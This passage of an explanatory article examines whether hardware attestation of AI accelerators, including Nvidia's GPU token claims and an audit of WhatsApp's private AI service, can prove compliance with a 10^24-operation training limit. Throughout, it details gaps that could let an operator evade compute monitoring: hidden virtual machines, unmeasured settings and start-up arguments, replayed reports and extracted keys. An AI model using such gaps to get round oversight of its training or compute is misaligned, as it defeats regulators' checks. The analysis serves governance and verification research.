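# Device attestation for AI accelerators: what a valid statement from each chip proves about compliance

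## What attestation is and what a compliance rule asks

Attestation is a procedure by which a device proves facts about its identity and state to a remote party. The device signs the facts with a key tied to its hardware, and the remote party checks the signature. Laptops, phones and routers can do this, and so can newer AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as data centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). The commercial reason for attestation is that cloud customers want evidence that the hardware they rent is genuine and that its owner cannot read their data.

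Policy researchers also see attestation as a possible way for governments to check whether a chip's operator obeys a licence, an export rule or a treaty. The check would perhaps be possible if the chip can prove what it is and which firmware it runs (the low-level software that starts and controls it). Governments now rely mostly on what operators tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

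Valid attestation from every chip would not prove that an operator is complying. For example, an operator might declare that all 10,000 accelerators in a data centre answer users' queries with existing models. An inspector requests attestation from every chip, and every attestation token (the signed verdict of the service that checks a chip's statement) correctly shows that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. A hundred of the chips could still be training a new model that the operator has told nobody about. The tokens would still be true, because genuine chips with approved firmware can train models as well as answer queries.

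*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a case of this kind. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.) The hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones, starts a second virtual machine beside the one the inspector checked, so the operator does not have to set chips aside. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, one per cent of the site's capacity reaches 10^24 operations, the limit in one draft treaty, in about 116 days.

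### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects an approved hash function to be one-way and collision-resistant, which means nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a hash chosen in advance, or two inputs that give the same hash. We can therefore treat two firmware files with the same hash as the same file. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of firmware, software or settings that the device records.

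Devices usually take measurements in stages while they start up. In an example from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the reference architecture for remote attestation, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before handing control to it, and the bootloader then measures the core of the operating system. Many devices fold the successive measurements into one register by the rule

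R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where H is the hash function, m is the measurement of the next component and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they started, and a program that starts late cannot wipe out the record of what started before it. Nothing measures the first stage, though. Whoever reads the result has to take that stage on trust.

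A measurement identifies a piece of code but doesn't show whether the code is any good. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many of the specifications in this area, points out that a software hash becomes meaningful only once somebody has tied it to something real, such as an audit.

A signature connects the measurement to a device. The device signs its reports with a private key, called its attestation key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, the technique provides authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation (the signer cannot later deny having signed). A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this statement, but not that the statement is true, because a device with faulty firmware can sign a wrong one.

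A chain of certificates shows a checker that the attestation key belongs to a real chip. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. The manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into each chip, and its certificate authority certifies the chip's key, which in turn certifies the attestation key. Without the chain, as Gloria Z observes, a checker learns only that some key signed the hash.

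The chain ends at a certificate that the checker already holds and does not check. That certificate and the hardware beneath the first measurement make up the root of trust, on which all later checks depend. NIST's *roots of trust* entry includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a report to be true. It is much larger than the root of trust, and a flaw anywhere in it can make a properly signed report wrong.

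### One exchange from request to decision

Intel (2026) documents a commercial service that attests up to eight Nvidia GPUs in a single request. The exchange works as follows, with product names omitted.

1. The party that wants to know sends a request containing a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.
2. The device gathers its measurements. It took most of them earlier, when it started up.
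3. The chip combines the measurements, its identity data and the nonce, and signs them with its attestation key. The result is the attestation report. The GPU's driver, which runs on the server that houses the GPU, passes the report on together with the certificate chain.
4. The verifier, a service that may belong to the manufacturer or to somebody else, follows the certificates back to the root, looks up whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them, and checks the nonce. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the approved measurements that the manufacturer usually publishes. Intel refers to "golden measurements" and, for the GPU part, forwards the report to Nvidia's own verification service.
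5. The verifier signs its verdict. This is the attestation token, and in the GPU case it contains an entry for each chip and one overall true or false.
6. The relying party, meaning whoever acts on the verdict, checks the verifier's signature and decides what to do.

The sixth step is easy to neglect. The Trusted Computing Group warns that attestation has no effect on security if tokens are only stored in a log that nobody reads. A licensing office that collects tokens but has no plan for missing or failed ones would have the same problem.

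Intel treats the GPU and a confidential virtual machine as a pair. A confidential virtual machine is one whose memory the processor encrypts to protect it from the host machine's owner, and whose starting state the processor can attest. The virtual machine establishes trust in the GPU and manages the encrypted channel to it, so Intel prefers a combined attestation of both to one of the GPU alone.

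If the returned nonce matches the one sent, the checker knows that the device signed the report after the nonce was created, but not how old the measurements are. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may store values at start-up and sign them long afterwards, and that its state may change immediately after it signs.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

The names of the roles come from *RFC 9334*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Its status is informational, though it is often described as the standard for remote attestation. It has the consensus of the IETF community and defines a vocabulary but no protocol.

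Birkholz and colleagues define each role by what it produces and consumes. The attester, typically a device, produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence under a policy and produces an attestation result. The relying party applies its own policy to that result and acts. The evidence corresponds to the attestation report, and the attestation result to the token. Two other roles supply the verifier with information. An endorser vouches that the device measures and signs as it should, and a reference value provider supplies the approved measurements. The manufacturer typically fills both roles. Where it also runs the verifier, as Nvidia does for its GPUs, one company fills three of the five roles.

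A compliance scheme would have to write the relying party's separate policy itself. *RFC 9334* gives the example of a company that uses attestation to guard its network. The company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. The manufacturer's endorsement helps to authenticate a laptop but is not enough on its own to authorise it. An export authority faces the same problem with a smuggled accelerator, because the chip is still genuine.

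It also matters who carries the messages. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester obtains a token from the verifier and shows it to one relying party after another. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw report and forwards it to a verifier it trusts. Under the passport model, an operator who collects the tokens can choose which chips to present. The background-check model lets the licensing office see each exchange more directly, but the office still has to know which chips to ask about.

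The term "verifier" has two meanings in the sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed treatment of the treaty case, uses "Verifier" for the government or international body that checks on a "Prover". In *RFC 9334*, that body is a relying party, and the verifier is the service that examines reports.

### The yardstick: 10^24 operations

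Every case below is tested against the same rule: no training run may exceed 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) without a licence. These operations are the additions and multiplications that make up training, and the limit applies to their total over the whole run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms, notes that an agreement could instead set its threshold as a processing speed, in operations per second, and the two are easy to confuse.

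The 10^24 threshold comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft is stricter than the yardstick. It bans training above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the current version also prohibits further training of an existing model ("post-training") above 10^23. The yardstick uses the same 10^24 threshold but allows training above it with a licence, so such training is banned only if the office grants no licences.

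A threshold of 10^24 operations is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The EU's AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities" only above 10^25, and a reader of MIRI's explanation of the thresholds added that California's law SB 53 starts at 10^26. MIRI argues that the threshold should err on the low side because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, especially since the computation needed for a given level of ability falls at least threefold a year. Someone who rejects that argument can still use the number as a test. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish showing that a model took fewer than X operations from showing that a limit of X makes anybody safer.

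The arithmetic of the limit is short. A run on N chips, each doing s useful operations per second for t seconds, takes

C = N × s × t

operations in total. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would need 730 days to reach 10^24, which implies that s is about 10^15, the same speed as in the example of the 10,000-chip site. At that speed 1,000 chips need under 12 days. The whole site, put to work on one model, would cross the line in 28 hours. The cost is around a million dollars.

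An ordinary attestation report contains none of the three quantities. It covers the identity and firmware of one chip at roughly one moment. The rule is a negative statement about every chip the operator can reach, over the whole period in which it applies. Inferring compliance from the report therefore requires several further premises, and Baker and colleagues divide the work into four parts: the declared uses of computing power must be the real ones, those uses must comply with the rule, there must be no undeclared use at known sites, and there must be no hidden sites. An evader needs to break only one of these conditions and will choose the one where detection is least likely, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there, however strong the other checks are.

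For export rules, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates verifying a chip's location, its user and its use. The yardstick is a rule about use, but an office that has lost track of where a chip is or who runs it will struggle to find out what the chip is used for.

### Seven questions

The exchange described above was designed to check whether the chip is genuine and its firmware is approved, using the certificate chain and the reference values. "Approved" here means only that the firmware matches a version the manufacturer released. A licensing office may never have reviewed it.

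Any change to the material the chip measures alters the hash, but changes to anything else do not. The settings, the files that a program loads later and the training code itself may all be unmeasured. Even if the chip measures everything that matters, the hash helps little if nobody has examined the code behind it. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that an unexplained hash is useless against a state that forces a cloud company to install a compromised build.

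An attestation report can go out of date, and the key that signs it can be stolen. A large site could complete a full run in 28 hours, so a weekly check could miss the run entirely, even if the check covered the workload. A newly discovered flaw can also make an old report less reliable. Gloria Z would have an auditor treat earlier firmware versions as insecure as soon as a flaw in them becomes known. A stolen attestation key does more damage than either problem, because whoever holds it can sign any measurements without the chip, and the signature will pass verification.

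*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation mechanism supplies a device identity and signed measurements but no information about the machine's physical location. An authority can register chips by recording each one's identity and expected location. Attestation can then confirm a chip's identity, but confirming its location requires another method.

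Checking compliance requires knowing whether any chips are missing, but a report is evidence only about the chip that signed it. If a registered chip stops responding, the authority can see the gap in its list, but the tokens won't reveal a chip it has never heard of. The MIRI draft tries to limit this problem by forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, a limit chosen partly because of the two years that 16 such chips would need. Enforcing that limit also requires finding the clusters that break it, which is difficult.

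The licence depends on what the chips computed, which firmware measurements do not reveal. A workload certificate would provide this information in a signed record of which code, data and model a computation used and what it produced. Baker and colleagues outline how a chip's security features might support such certificates, and Ansari rates workload attestation on accelerators as still needing research and development before regulators could depend on it. Someone would also have to combine the certificates, because a run spread over a thousand chips would otherwise look like a thousand small computations rather than work on one model.

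Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. A bank that rents GPUs may reasonably trust their manufacturer, which could lose customers if it vouched falsely. A government checking on a rival has to consider that the rival may have leverage over the manufacturer, the verifier or both. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely solely on hardware companies from a single country.

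## Nvidia's attestation token, claim by claim

Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, at version 3.0, lists the claims that the company's verification service puts in an attestation token, so we can check whether any of them bears on a limit of 10^24 operations. A claim is a named field with a value such as true, false or a version number. The list defines six claims about a request as a whole and 31 about each GPU in the request. Some claims repeat data that the chip supplied about itself, but most give the result of a check that the verifier ran. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, tokens for the Blackwell generation have the same structure and claims as those for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

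### How a GPU gets its identity

Nvidia has published only an overview of how its GPUs create and protect their keys. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the details for the H100 by intercepting calls between Nvidia's software and the chip, extracting reports and certificates, and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. Some points stayed unclear. For instance, a talk at Nvidia's developer conference and the patents describe different internal security processors as handling attestation. This makes little difference to security, because a user has to trust both processors anyway.

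Each chip's identity starts with a unique secret key that Nvidia fuses into the chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards and, by Gu and colleagues' account, only one internal processor can read it. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a similar arrangement for Blackwell, in which the fused key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host machine.

On the H100, the fused key does not sign the reports. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory launches the boot process, and the chip loads and authenticates the first piece of firmware that Nvidia can update. The GPU then mixes the fused secret with measurements of particular firmware to obtain its attestation key:

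attestation key = F(fused secret, firmware measurements)

where F stands for the derivation. A chip that starts with different firmware at this stage ends up with a different attestation key. This should help if a flaw in one firmware version exposes the key, because an update would give the chip a new one. There is no such remedy for the fused key, which signs the certificate for the attestation key. Anyone who extracted it could certify attestation keys of their own.

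Five certificates link the attestation key to Nvidia. From the top down, they are the root certificate, a model certificate, a provisioner certificate, the chip's identity certificate and the attestation certificate. The verifier gets the last two from the GPU and the other three from the driver. It then replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could otherwise deliver a false chain with a false root. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* treats any number of certificates other than five as a failure.

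The GPU also has secure boot, a protection separate from measurement. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and that the hardware blocks changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. A remote party still needs the measurements to learn which of Nvidia's many signed versions is running.

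### From the chip's report to Nvidia's verdict

The attestation report that Gu and colleagues describe contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Nvidia sorts the measured components into six kinds:

- the fixed hardware configuration
- the firmware, including the video BIOS (VBIOS) in the GPU's own flash memory
- the state of the hardware as it initialises
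- dynamic states and settings during operation
- microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU
- signed proprietary data

The match cannot cover the customer's program, although the term "dynamic states" might suggest that the chip measures it. Nvidia generates the reference values when it builds each release of the driver and the VBIOS, so they cannot depend on a model that a customer trains later.

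Nvidia distributes the reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. The verifier reads the two version numbers from the report and downloads one manifest for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks each manifest's signature and certificate chain, then compares the chip's records with the values in the manifests. An IETF wiki page shows how to query Nvidia's public service for a list of the manifests, which also cover network cards and switches. A licensing office could therefore find out, without the operator's help, which firmware releases exist and which hashes they should produce. It would not learn what the firmware does, because the manifests supply hashes and Nvidia keeps most of the relevant code closed.

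The verifier next checks for revocation through Nvidia's Online Certificate Status Protocol service, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for a given certificate. The sample response in Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists the next update as exactly one day after the response. A verifier that reused such a response could miss a revocation for most of a day, and the 10,000-chip site can reach the limit in only 28 hours. The token therefore includes a claim that the revocation response contains the verifier's own nonce and is not a replay.

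Nvidia can revoke the certificates of both chips and software. If it has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain, the troubleshooting guide recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. If it has revoked a manifest's certificate, the user has to switch to another version of the driver or VBIOS. Nvidia can therefore withdraw approval from a release after somebody finds a flaw in it, but revocation can come late and does nothing about an extracted key that nobody has reported.

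Nvidia marks the manifests of pre-release drivers with a "certificate hold". Nvidia's *Releases* records that these drivers used to pass attestation. Since version 3.3 of the service, in December 2024, they fail unless the client adds a setting to the request that accepts them. The sender therefore has some influence over what counts as a pass, so a licensing office would want to send the request itself, or at least check for the warning claim that the service fills in when a certificate is on hold.

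Nvidia runs its Remote Attestation Service in the cloud, inside an isolated environment that can produce its own attestation. The service's software is still part of the trusted computing base, and its release history lists fixes for security vulnerabilities in three versions between January and April 2025. The service returns a detached bundle that follows RFC 9711, the IETF's standard for attestation tokens, and contains one overall token and a separate token for each device. The overall token includes a digest of the device claims, so an operator cannot swap in the result for a different GPU without detection.

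A customer can also run a verifier locally. Nvidia recommends the cloud route, as the title of its page *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* indicates, but on that route Nvidia judges its own chips.

### What each group of claims proves

**Hardware model and identifier.** The token gives the GPU's model, a unique identifier and an identifier for the firmware's manufacturer. Together with a valid signature and certificate chain, these prove that a particular genuine chip signed the report. They are probably the most useful claims for a licensing office, which can compare the unique identifier with its list of registered chips. Another claim confirms that the chip's generation is supported. That claim's description still names only Ampere and Hopper, although the service has supported Blackwell since January 2025, so an office should not take every claim's description literally.

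**Driver and firmware versions.** These claims are text strings such as 550.90.07 for the driver and 96.00.9F.00.01 for the VBIOS. Separate claims confirm that the versions in the manifests match those reported for the GPU. The driver version does not prove that the driver, which runs on the server's main processor, is unmodified. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that attestation still passed with a modified driver they had compiled and loaded. The reply explained that the driver loads firmware onto the GPU, that the GPU measures this firmware, and that Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The developer also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply did not answer that.

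A token with driver version 550.90.07 proves that the GPU received that release's firmware, but not that the server is running Nvidia's unmodified driver. To establish that, the office would need attestation of the virtual machine that runs the driver. This matters for compliance because the driver would be a convenient place to log the work sent to a GPU, and an operator who can alter the driver can also alter the log.

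**Secure boot and debug state.** One claim gives the state of secure boot, and another gives the state of the GPU's debug facilities. Together they can prove that the chip accepts only signed firmware and that debugging is disabled. The documentation for Nvidia's command-line tool includes a sample policy for relying parties, which requires only that every device is a GPU, secure boot is on and debugging is disabled. This is a sensible minimum for a customer with secrets to protect, but a licensing authority that copied it would not be checking how the chip is used.

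**Nonce match.** A nonce match means that the number in the report equals the number supplied with the request. Nvidia's tool accepts evidence from a saved file as well as from a live GPU, so an operator who picks the nonce could submit last month's report and still get a match. The officer therefore has to issue a fresh nonce and then check that the same number appears in the token.

Even a correct nonce shows only when the signature was made, and no claim in the list gives the time of the measurements. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a common token format for a confidential virtual machine and its GPUs. A later version of the draft, *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), warns that the combined result reflects the security state only at the time the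 evidence was collected. Adding a GPU to the running machine would break the assumptions behind that result.

**Certificate status.** The token covers three certificate chains: the chip's, the driver manifest's and the VBIOS manifest's. For each, it gives the expiry date, a status (valid, expired, invalid or revoked), the revocation service's response and any reason for revocation. Version 2.0 of the claims reduced most of this to a single true or false per chain. The newer format lets an officer distinguish an expired certificate from one that Nvidia has revoked, which call for different actions. Another claim confirms that the firmware identifier in the chip's certificate matches the one in its report, which links the key that signed the report to the firmware the report describes.

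**Measurement match.** The `measres` claim is either "success" or "fail". Success means the GPU's measurements equal the values in Nvidia's manifests. Several supporting claims confirm that the verifier found the manifests, could read them, and detected no conflict between the two manifests.

A GPU can fail attestation even if no one has tampered with it. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the hardware configuration and therefore the measurements. Nvidia warns that these GPUs can fail attestation with several older drivers, including 550.90.07, the version its claims list uses as an example. An office that treated every failed token as a violation would accuse some owners of repaired chips. It would also have little evidence of what caused a failure, because the version 3.0 claims list has only the overall result, while version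 1.0 included the individual records that did not match.

A successful result also doesn't prove that the firmware is sound. Gu and colleagues tested an H100 with ordinary releases of Nvidia's software and found that some information about the commands passing between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU was unencrypted, although the contents of the commands were encrypted. Somebody who controlled the host could read this information and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers also found 1,042 control register fields that the host could still read in confidential mode. Nvidia has not published what most registers do.

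Attestation would not reveal weaknesses of this kind. The reference values describe the release that Nvidia built, including its flaws, so a chip running a flawed release matches them until Nvidia revokes the manifest. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, and a future release could fix the weaknesses. That release would have new reference values, and "success" would still mean that the chip's measurements match them.

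Nvidia describes attestation as confirming that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The token's claims support the first two descriptions for the GPU and its firmware. "Operating as intended" refers to the configuration in Nvidia's manifests, though a regulator might take it to cover what the chip is used for. A GPU training an unlicensed model can still match that configuration.

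### A licensing officer reads a token

Suppose a licensing officer checks the site with 10,000 H100s, whose operator has declared that the chips only answer users' queries. The officer sends a fresh nonce for each request and receives results for every registered chip. Each request covers eight GPUs, so the officer gets 1,250 overall tokens, and the overall result in each is true. Every GPU's entry shows a registered identifier, known driver and VBIOS versions, secure boot on, debugging off, a matching nonce, valid certificates and a successful measurement match.

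The officer now has to decide whether anyone at the site has trained a model using more than 10^24 operations. The officer first looks for the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, then for anything else that would identify a training run.

| What the officer needs | Nearest claim | What the claim supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used in one run | Unique identifier | Which chips answered, but not which of them worked together |
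| Operations per second | Hardware model | A way to look up the chip's maximum speed |
| Duration of the run | Nonce | Evidence that the chip signed after the request |
| Model and training code | Measurement match | Evidence about the GPU's firmware and settings |
| User | None | Nothing |
| Place | Links to switches (optional) | The GPU's connections to nearby switch chips |

The overall token's "subject" field identifies the subject of the claims, not the person or company using the GPU. The optional claim about switches lists the interfaces between a GPU and the NVSwitch chips that join it to other GPUs. This may help show how a server is wired, but it doesn't show which country the server is in.

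Nvidia collects IP addresses together with the unique identity of each GPU, according to the privacy notice for its attestation service. An IP address roughly indicates where a request came from, though an operator can route requests through another country. The token's claims do not include the address, so the officer would have to obtain it from Nvidia separately.

The token does let the officer calculate a ceiling on the operator's computation. If an operator has only 31 H100s and no access to other chips, and each performs 10^15 operations per second, together they can perform about 9.8 × 10^23 operations in a year, just under the limit. The officer could then conclude, without knowing anything about the chips' work, that the operator had not broken the rule during that year. This assumes there are no other chips, which the officer cannot confirm from the tokens. A cautious office would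 also use the chip's highest possible speed instead of a typical one.

The ceiling for the 10,000-chip site passes 10^24 on the second day, so it doesn't help the officer, who would need to know what the chips actually did.

Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters, which measure activity on the chip, in full confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. An inspector would want them for much the same reason. Nvidia offers a development mode in which the counters work and the encryption stays on, but the troubleshooting guide lists that mode as a possible cause of a measurement mismatch. A chip in that mode may therefore fail the check that the officer relies on.

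Nvidia's newer software kit also supports attestation outside confidential computing, which Nvidia calls "general GPU attestation." This may suit a licensing office that wants to confirm the identity of chips without requiring operators to change how they run them. But none of the listed claims can hold a counter reading, so the office would receive any such reading from the operator's own software, without the chip's signature.

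A stricter policy would not solve the problem either, because a policy can only test fields that the token contains. The officer could improve on Nvidia's sample by accepting only registered identifiers and only firmware versions that the office has reviewed. The officer could also repeat the check every hour, or use Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia offers with attestation on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. But more frequent attestation only gives more recent evidence of the same facts about identity and firmware.

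The limits follow from the system's commercial purpose. A cloud customer who uses attestation to decide whether to send secrets to a GPU already knows which program it wants to run, so Nvidia didn't need to put that information in the token. In the licensing case, the officer doesn't know the program, and the inspected party may own the machine, have physical possession of it and write the code. Nvidia's white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats it covers.

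The confidential virtual machine's measurements come closest to describing the workload. For confidential workloads on Blackwell, Nvidia combines the GPU's report with measurements from the server's main processor, which can identify the software with which the virtual machine started. If that software included the training program, the office would have some evidence about its use. Confidential computing reduced throughput modestly, by between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent, in Nvidia's own tests of a Qwen model answering queries on its B300 system. Nvidia did not test training, where the reduction could differ.

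Confidential computing also splits a large run into small pieces. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that a confidential virtual machine can use at most eight GPUs, on both Hopper and Blackwell. Eight H100s would need nearly four years to reach 10^24 operations at the speed used above, so anyone who wanted to finish sooner would spread the run over many virtual machines. The officer would then have a separate set of evidence for each, and nothing in Nvidia's claims would show that the machines had worked on the same model.

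### Accelerators from other makers

Nvidia's service works only for Nvidia's devices. Several of its error codes are for certificate chains outside Nvidia's own certificate system, so it would reject a report from an AMD Instinct GPU, a Google TPU, an Amazon Trainium chip or a Huawei Ascend chip. A licence that covered those accelerators would need equivalent parts for every maker: a protected key in each chip, a certificate chain, signed measurements, published reference values and a way to revoke them.

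The references to AMD throughout Nvidia's documents concern SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors that protects virtual machines. Attestation from such a processor can cover the virtual machine that controls an Nvidia GPU, but it is not attestation of an AMD accelerator. An office that received an AMD-signed report would have to check which kind of chip produced it.

Other accelerators could in principle have comparable protections. Gu and colleagues cite research on confidential computing for two other types of AI chip, IPUs and NPUs, and observe that researchers can generally customise that hardware more freely than Nvidia's GPUs. TPUs and Trainium pose an additional difficulty because Google and Amazon run many of these chips in their own data centres. In those cases, the company vouching for the chip would also be the operator whose compliance was in question.

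## Private AI services: code and settings left out of the measurement

A private AI service runs a model on its users' confidential data and uses attestation to show them that the operator cannot read that data. Such a service resembles the licensing problem more closely than Nvidia's token does, because its measurements cover the program that runs the model as well as the chip's firmware. The operator writes that program and owns the machines, so a suspicious user is in much the same position as an inspector. WhatsApp's service is a good test case because its owner, Meta, hired the security company Trail of Bits to audit it and published the full report.

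### How WhatsApp's service uses attestation

WhatsApp encrypts messages from end to end, which normally keeps Meta's servers from reading them. But a language model that summarises a long conversation needs the plain text and usually has to run on a server. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) lists three requirements for a system that processes messages this way. Nobody outside the system, including Meta, may have access to the data during processing. Any attempt to change that must either stop the service or become publicly discoverable. Outside researchers must be able to check Meta's guarantees for themselves.

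*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the path of a request. The phone sends it through a relay owned by another company, Fastly. The relay removes the phone's IP address so that Meta cannot steer a chosen user towards a compromised machine. The request then reaches a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server processor, which the auditors call the Orchestrator. Before the phone sends any messages, it checks the Orchestrator's attestation report and requires proof that the measurement appears in a public log kept by Cloudflare. If a check fails, the phone closes the connection. The Orchestrator is meant to apply similar checks to two more confidential virtual machines, each with an Nvidia H100, one of which writes the summary while the other screens it.

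The phone checks the Orchestrator's measurement but never examines the GPUs. It relies on the measured code to check them and everything else further along. A licensing office could use the same arrangement by approving one program that enforces the rule and having it supervise the other machines. This works only if the measurement covers everything that can change what the program does.

### What the auditors found

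Six consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks on the audit in February 2025. They had the source code and access to the deployed machines, and they assumed an attacker inside Meta who could physically reach the servers. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could read user data during processing. They found 28 problems and rated eight high, four medium, four low and 12 informational. All eight high-rated problems concern the attestation evidence or how the service checked it.

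Two of the eight were about inputs that the measurement left out. When a WhatsApp virtual machine started, it read settings, certificates and log proofs from a disk image supplied by the host. One file on the disk set environment variables, which are named values that a program reads as it starts. Anyone who controlled the host could have used that file to make the virtual machine run their own code. The attestation report would still have been valid, because the measurement did not cover the disk image.

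The other omitted input was the set of ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The host supplied these tables too, and they can contain small programs. In a harmless test, the auditors showed that an altered table could write to the virtual machine's memory during start-up without changing the measurement.

To fix the problem with the tables, Meta put their expected hash into the measured start-up code, which now checks the host's tables against it. The settings file is still not measured, but the virtual machine now accepts only a fixed list of variables and restricts the length and characters of their values. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) draws a general rule from these fixes, which is that developers should either measure each piece of data the machine loads or treat it as hostile.

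WhatsApp's virtual machines switched on the H100's confidential mode but never verified an attestation report from the GPU, so they could not distinguish a genuine H100 from a device that imitated one. Meta added Nvidia's attestation tool and built the reference values into the image. At the time of the fix review, Meta had planned a revocation check but not yet added it, so a virtual machine could have kept accepting a firmware release after Nvidia withdrew it. A genuine report could also have come from a GPU in another machine.

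The table lists the eight high-rated findings and four lesser ones that bear on measurements and logs.

| Finding | Rating | After Meta's fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file outside the measurement | High | Resolved |
| Hardware description tables outside the measurement | High | Resolved |
| No check of GPU attestation | High | Resolved |
| No nonce in the attestation exchange | High | Resolved |
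| Patch level taken from the firmware's own statement | High | Resolved |
| Phones accepted entries from unmonitored test logs | High | Resolved |
| Phones accepted reports from processors that Meta did not own | High | Partly resolved |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the images from source code | High | Partly resolved |
| Hash of private files left out the file names | Low | Unresolved |
| Service started even if the check on private files failed | Low | Resolved |
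| Log entries never expired | Informational | Resolved |
| Log depended on Cloudflare's honesty | Informational | Unresolved |

Meta resolved 16 of the 28 findings, partly resolved four and left eight open. The eight open findings were all rated low or informational. Trail of Bits later wrote that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model. However, the fix review lists two of the high-rated findings as only partly resolved.

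One of those two resembles the problem of registered chips. The phone accepted a report from any genuine AMD processor, whoever owned it, although keys extracted from compromised AMD processors were already available online. Meta now publishes a digest of each processor certificate it uses. Hess and colleagues considered this a useful basis for later checks, but thought it did not fully establish where the processors came from or whether anyone had tampered with them.

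### One measurement, several behaviours

The omitted settings illustrate a general limit of hashing. A virtual machine starts from an image, which is the complete set of files that make up its system. What the machine does depends on the image and on everything the image reads:

measurement = H(image)

behaviour = F(image, settings, data)

The settings and data appear only in the second line, so they can change the behaviour without changing the measurement. Gloria Z thinks these gaps are perhaps the most likely way for such a scheme to fail. She says the measurement has to include feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), environment variables and start-up arguments if they affect the properties an auditor cares about.

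Start-up arguments could determine whether a training run exceeds the limit of 10^24 operations. Suppose a licensing office has approved a training program that performs 10^19 operations per step and takes the number of steps as an argument. A run of 10,000 steps uses 10^23 operations and is legal without a licence. A run of a million steps uses 10^25, ten times the limit, but has the same measurement. An argument that selected between answering queries and training would be an even bigger problem for the office, because a single approved image could then do both.

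Measuring every setting would also produce too many hashes for an office to review one by one. Twenty independent feature flags have more than a million possible combinations, each with its own hash. The office would have to approve a range for each setting and rely on measured code to reject anything outside it, much as Meta now does with its environment variables.

Even a hash of the right files can leave something out. WhatsApp's service treats model weights and prompts as private files, and it computes the digest of a pair of files as

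digest = H(H(file 1) ‖ H(file 2))

with the files in alphabetical order of their names. The digest does not include the names themselves. Hess and colleagues give the example of two prompts, one for long conversations and one for short ones. If somebody renames the files but keeps their order, the service can use the short prompt for long conversations while the digest stays the same.

Meta left this finding unresolved, arguing that private files cannot introduce unmeasured code and that its internal controls make misuse harder. That is reasonable if the concern is privacy. A licensing office would have more reason to worry about a digest that does not record which file served as the model, because it may need to know exactly which model a machine loaded.

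### From launch to running

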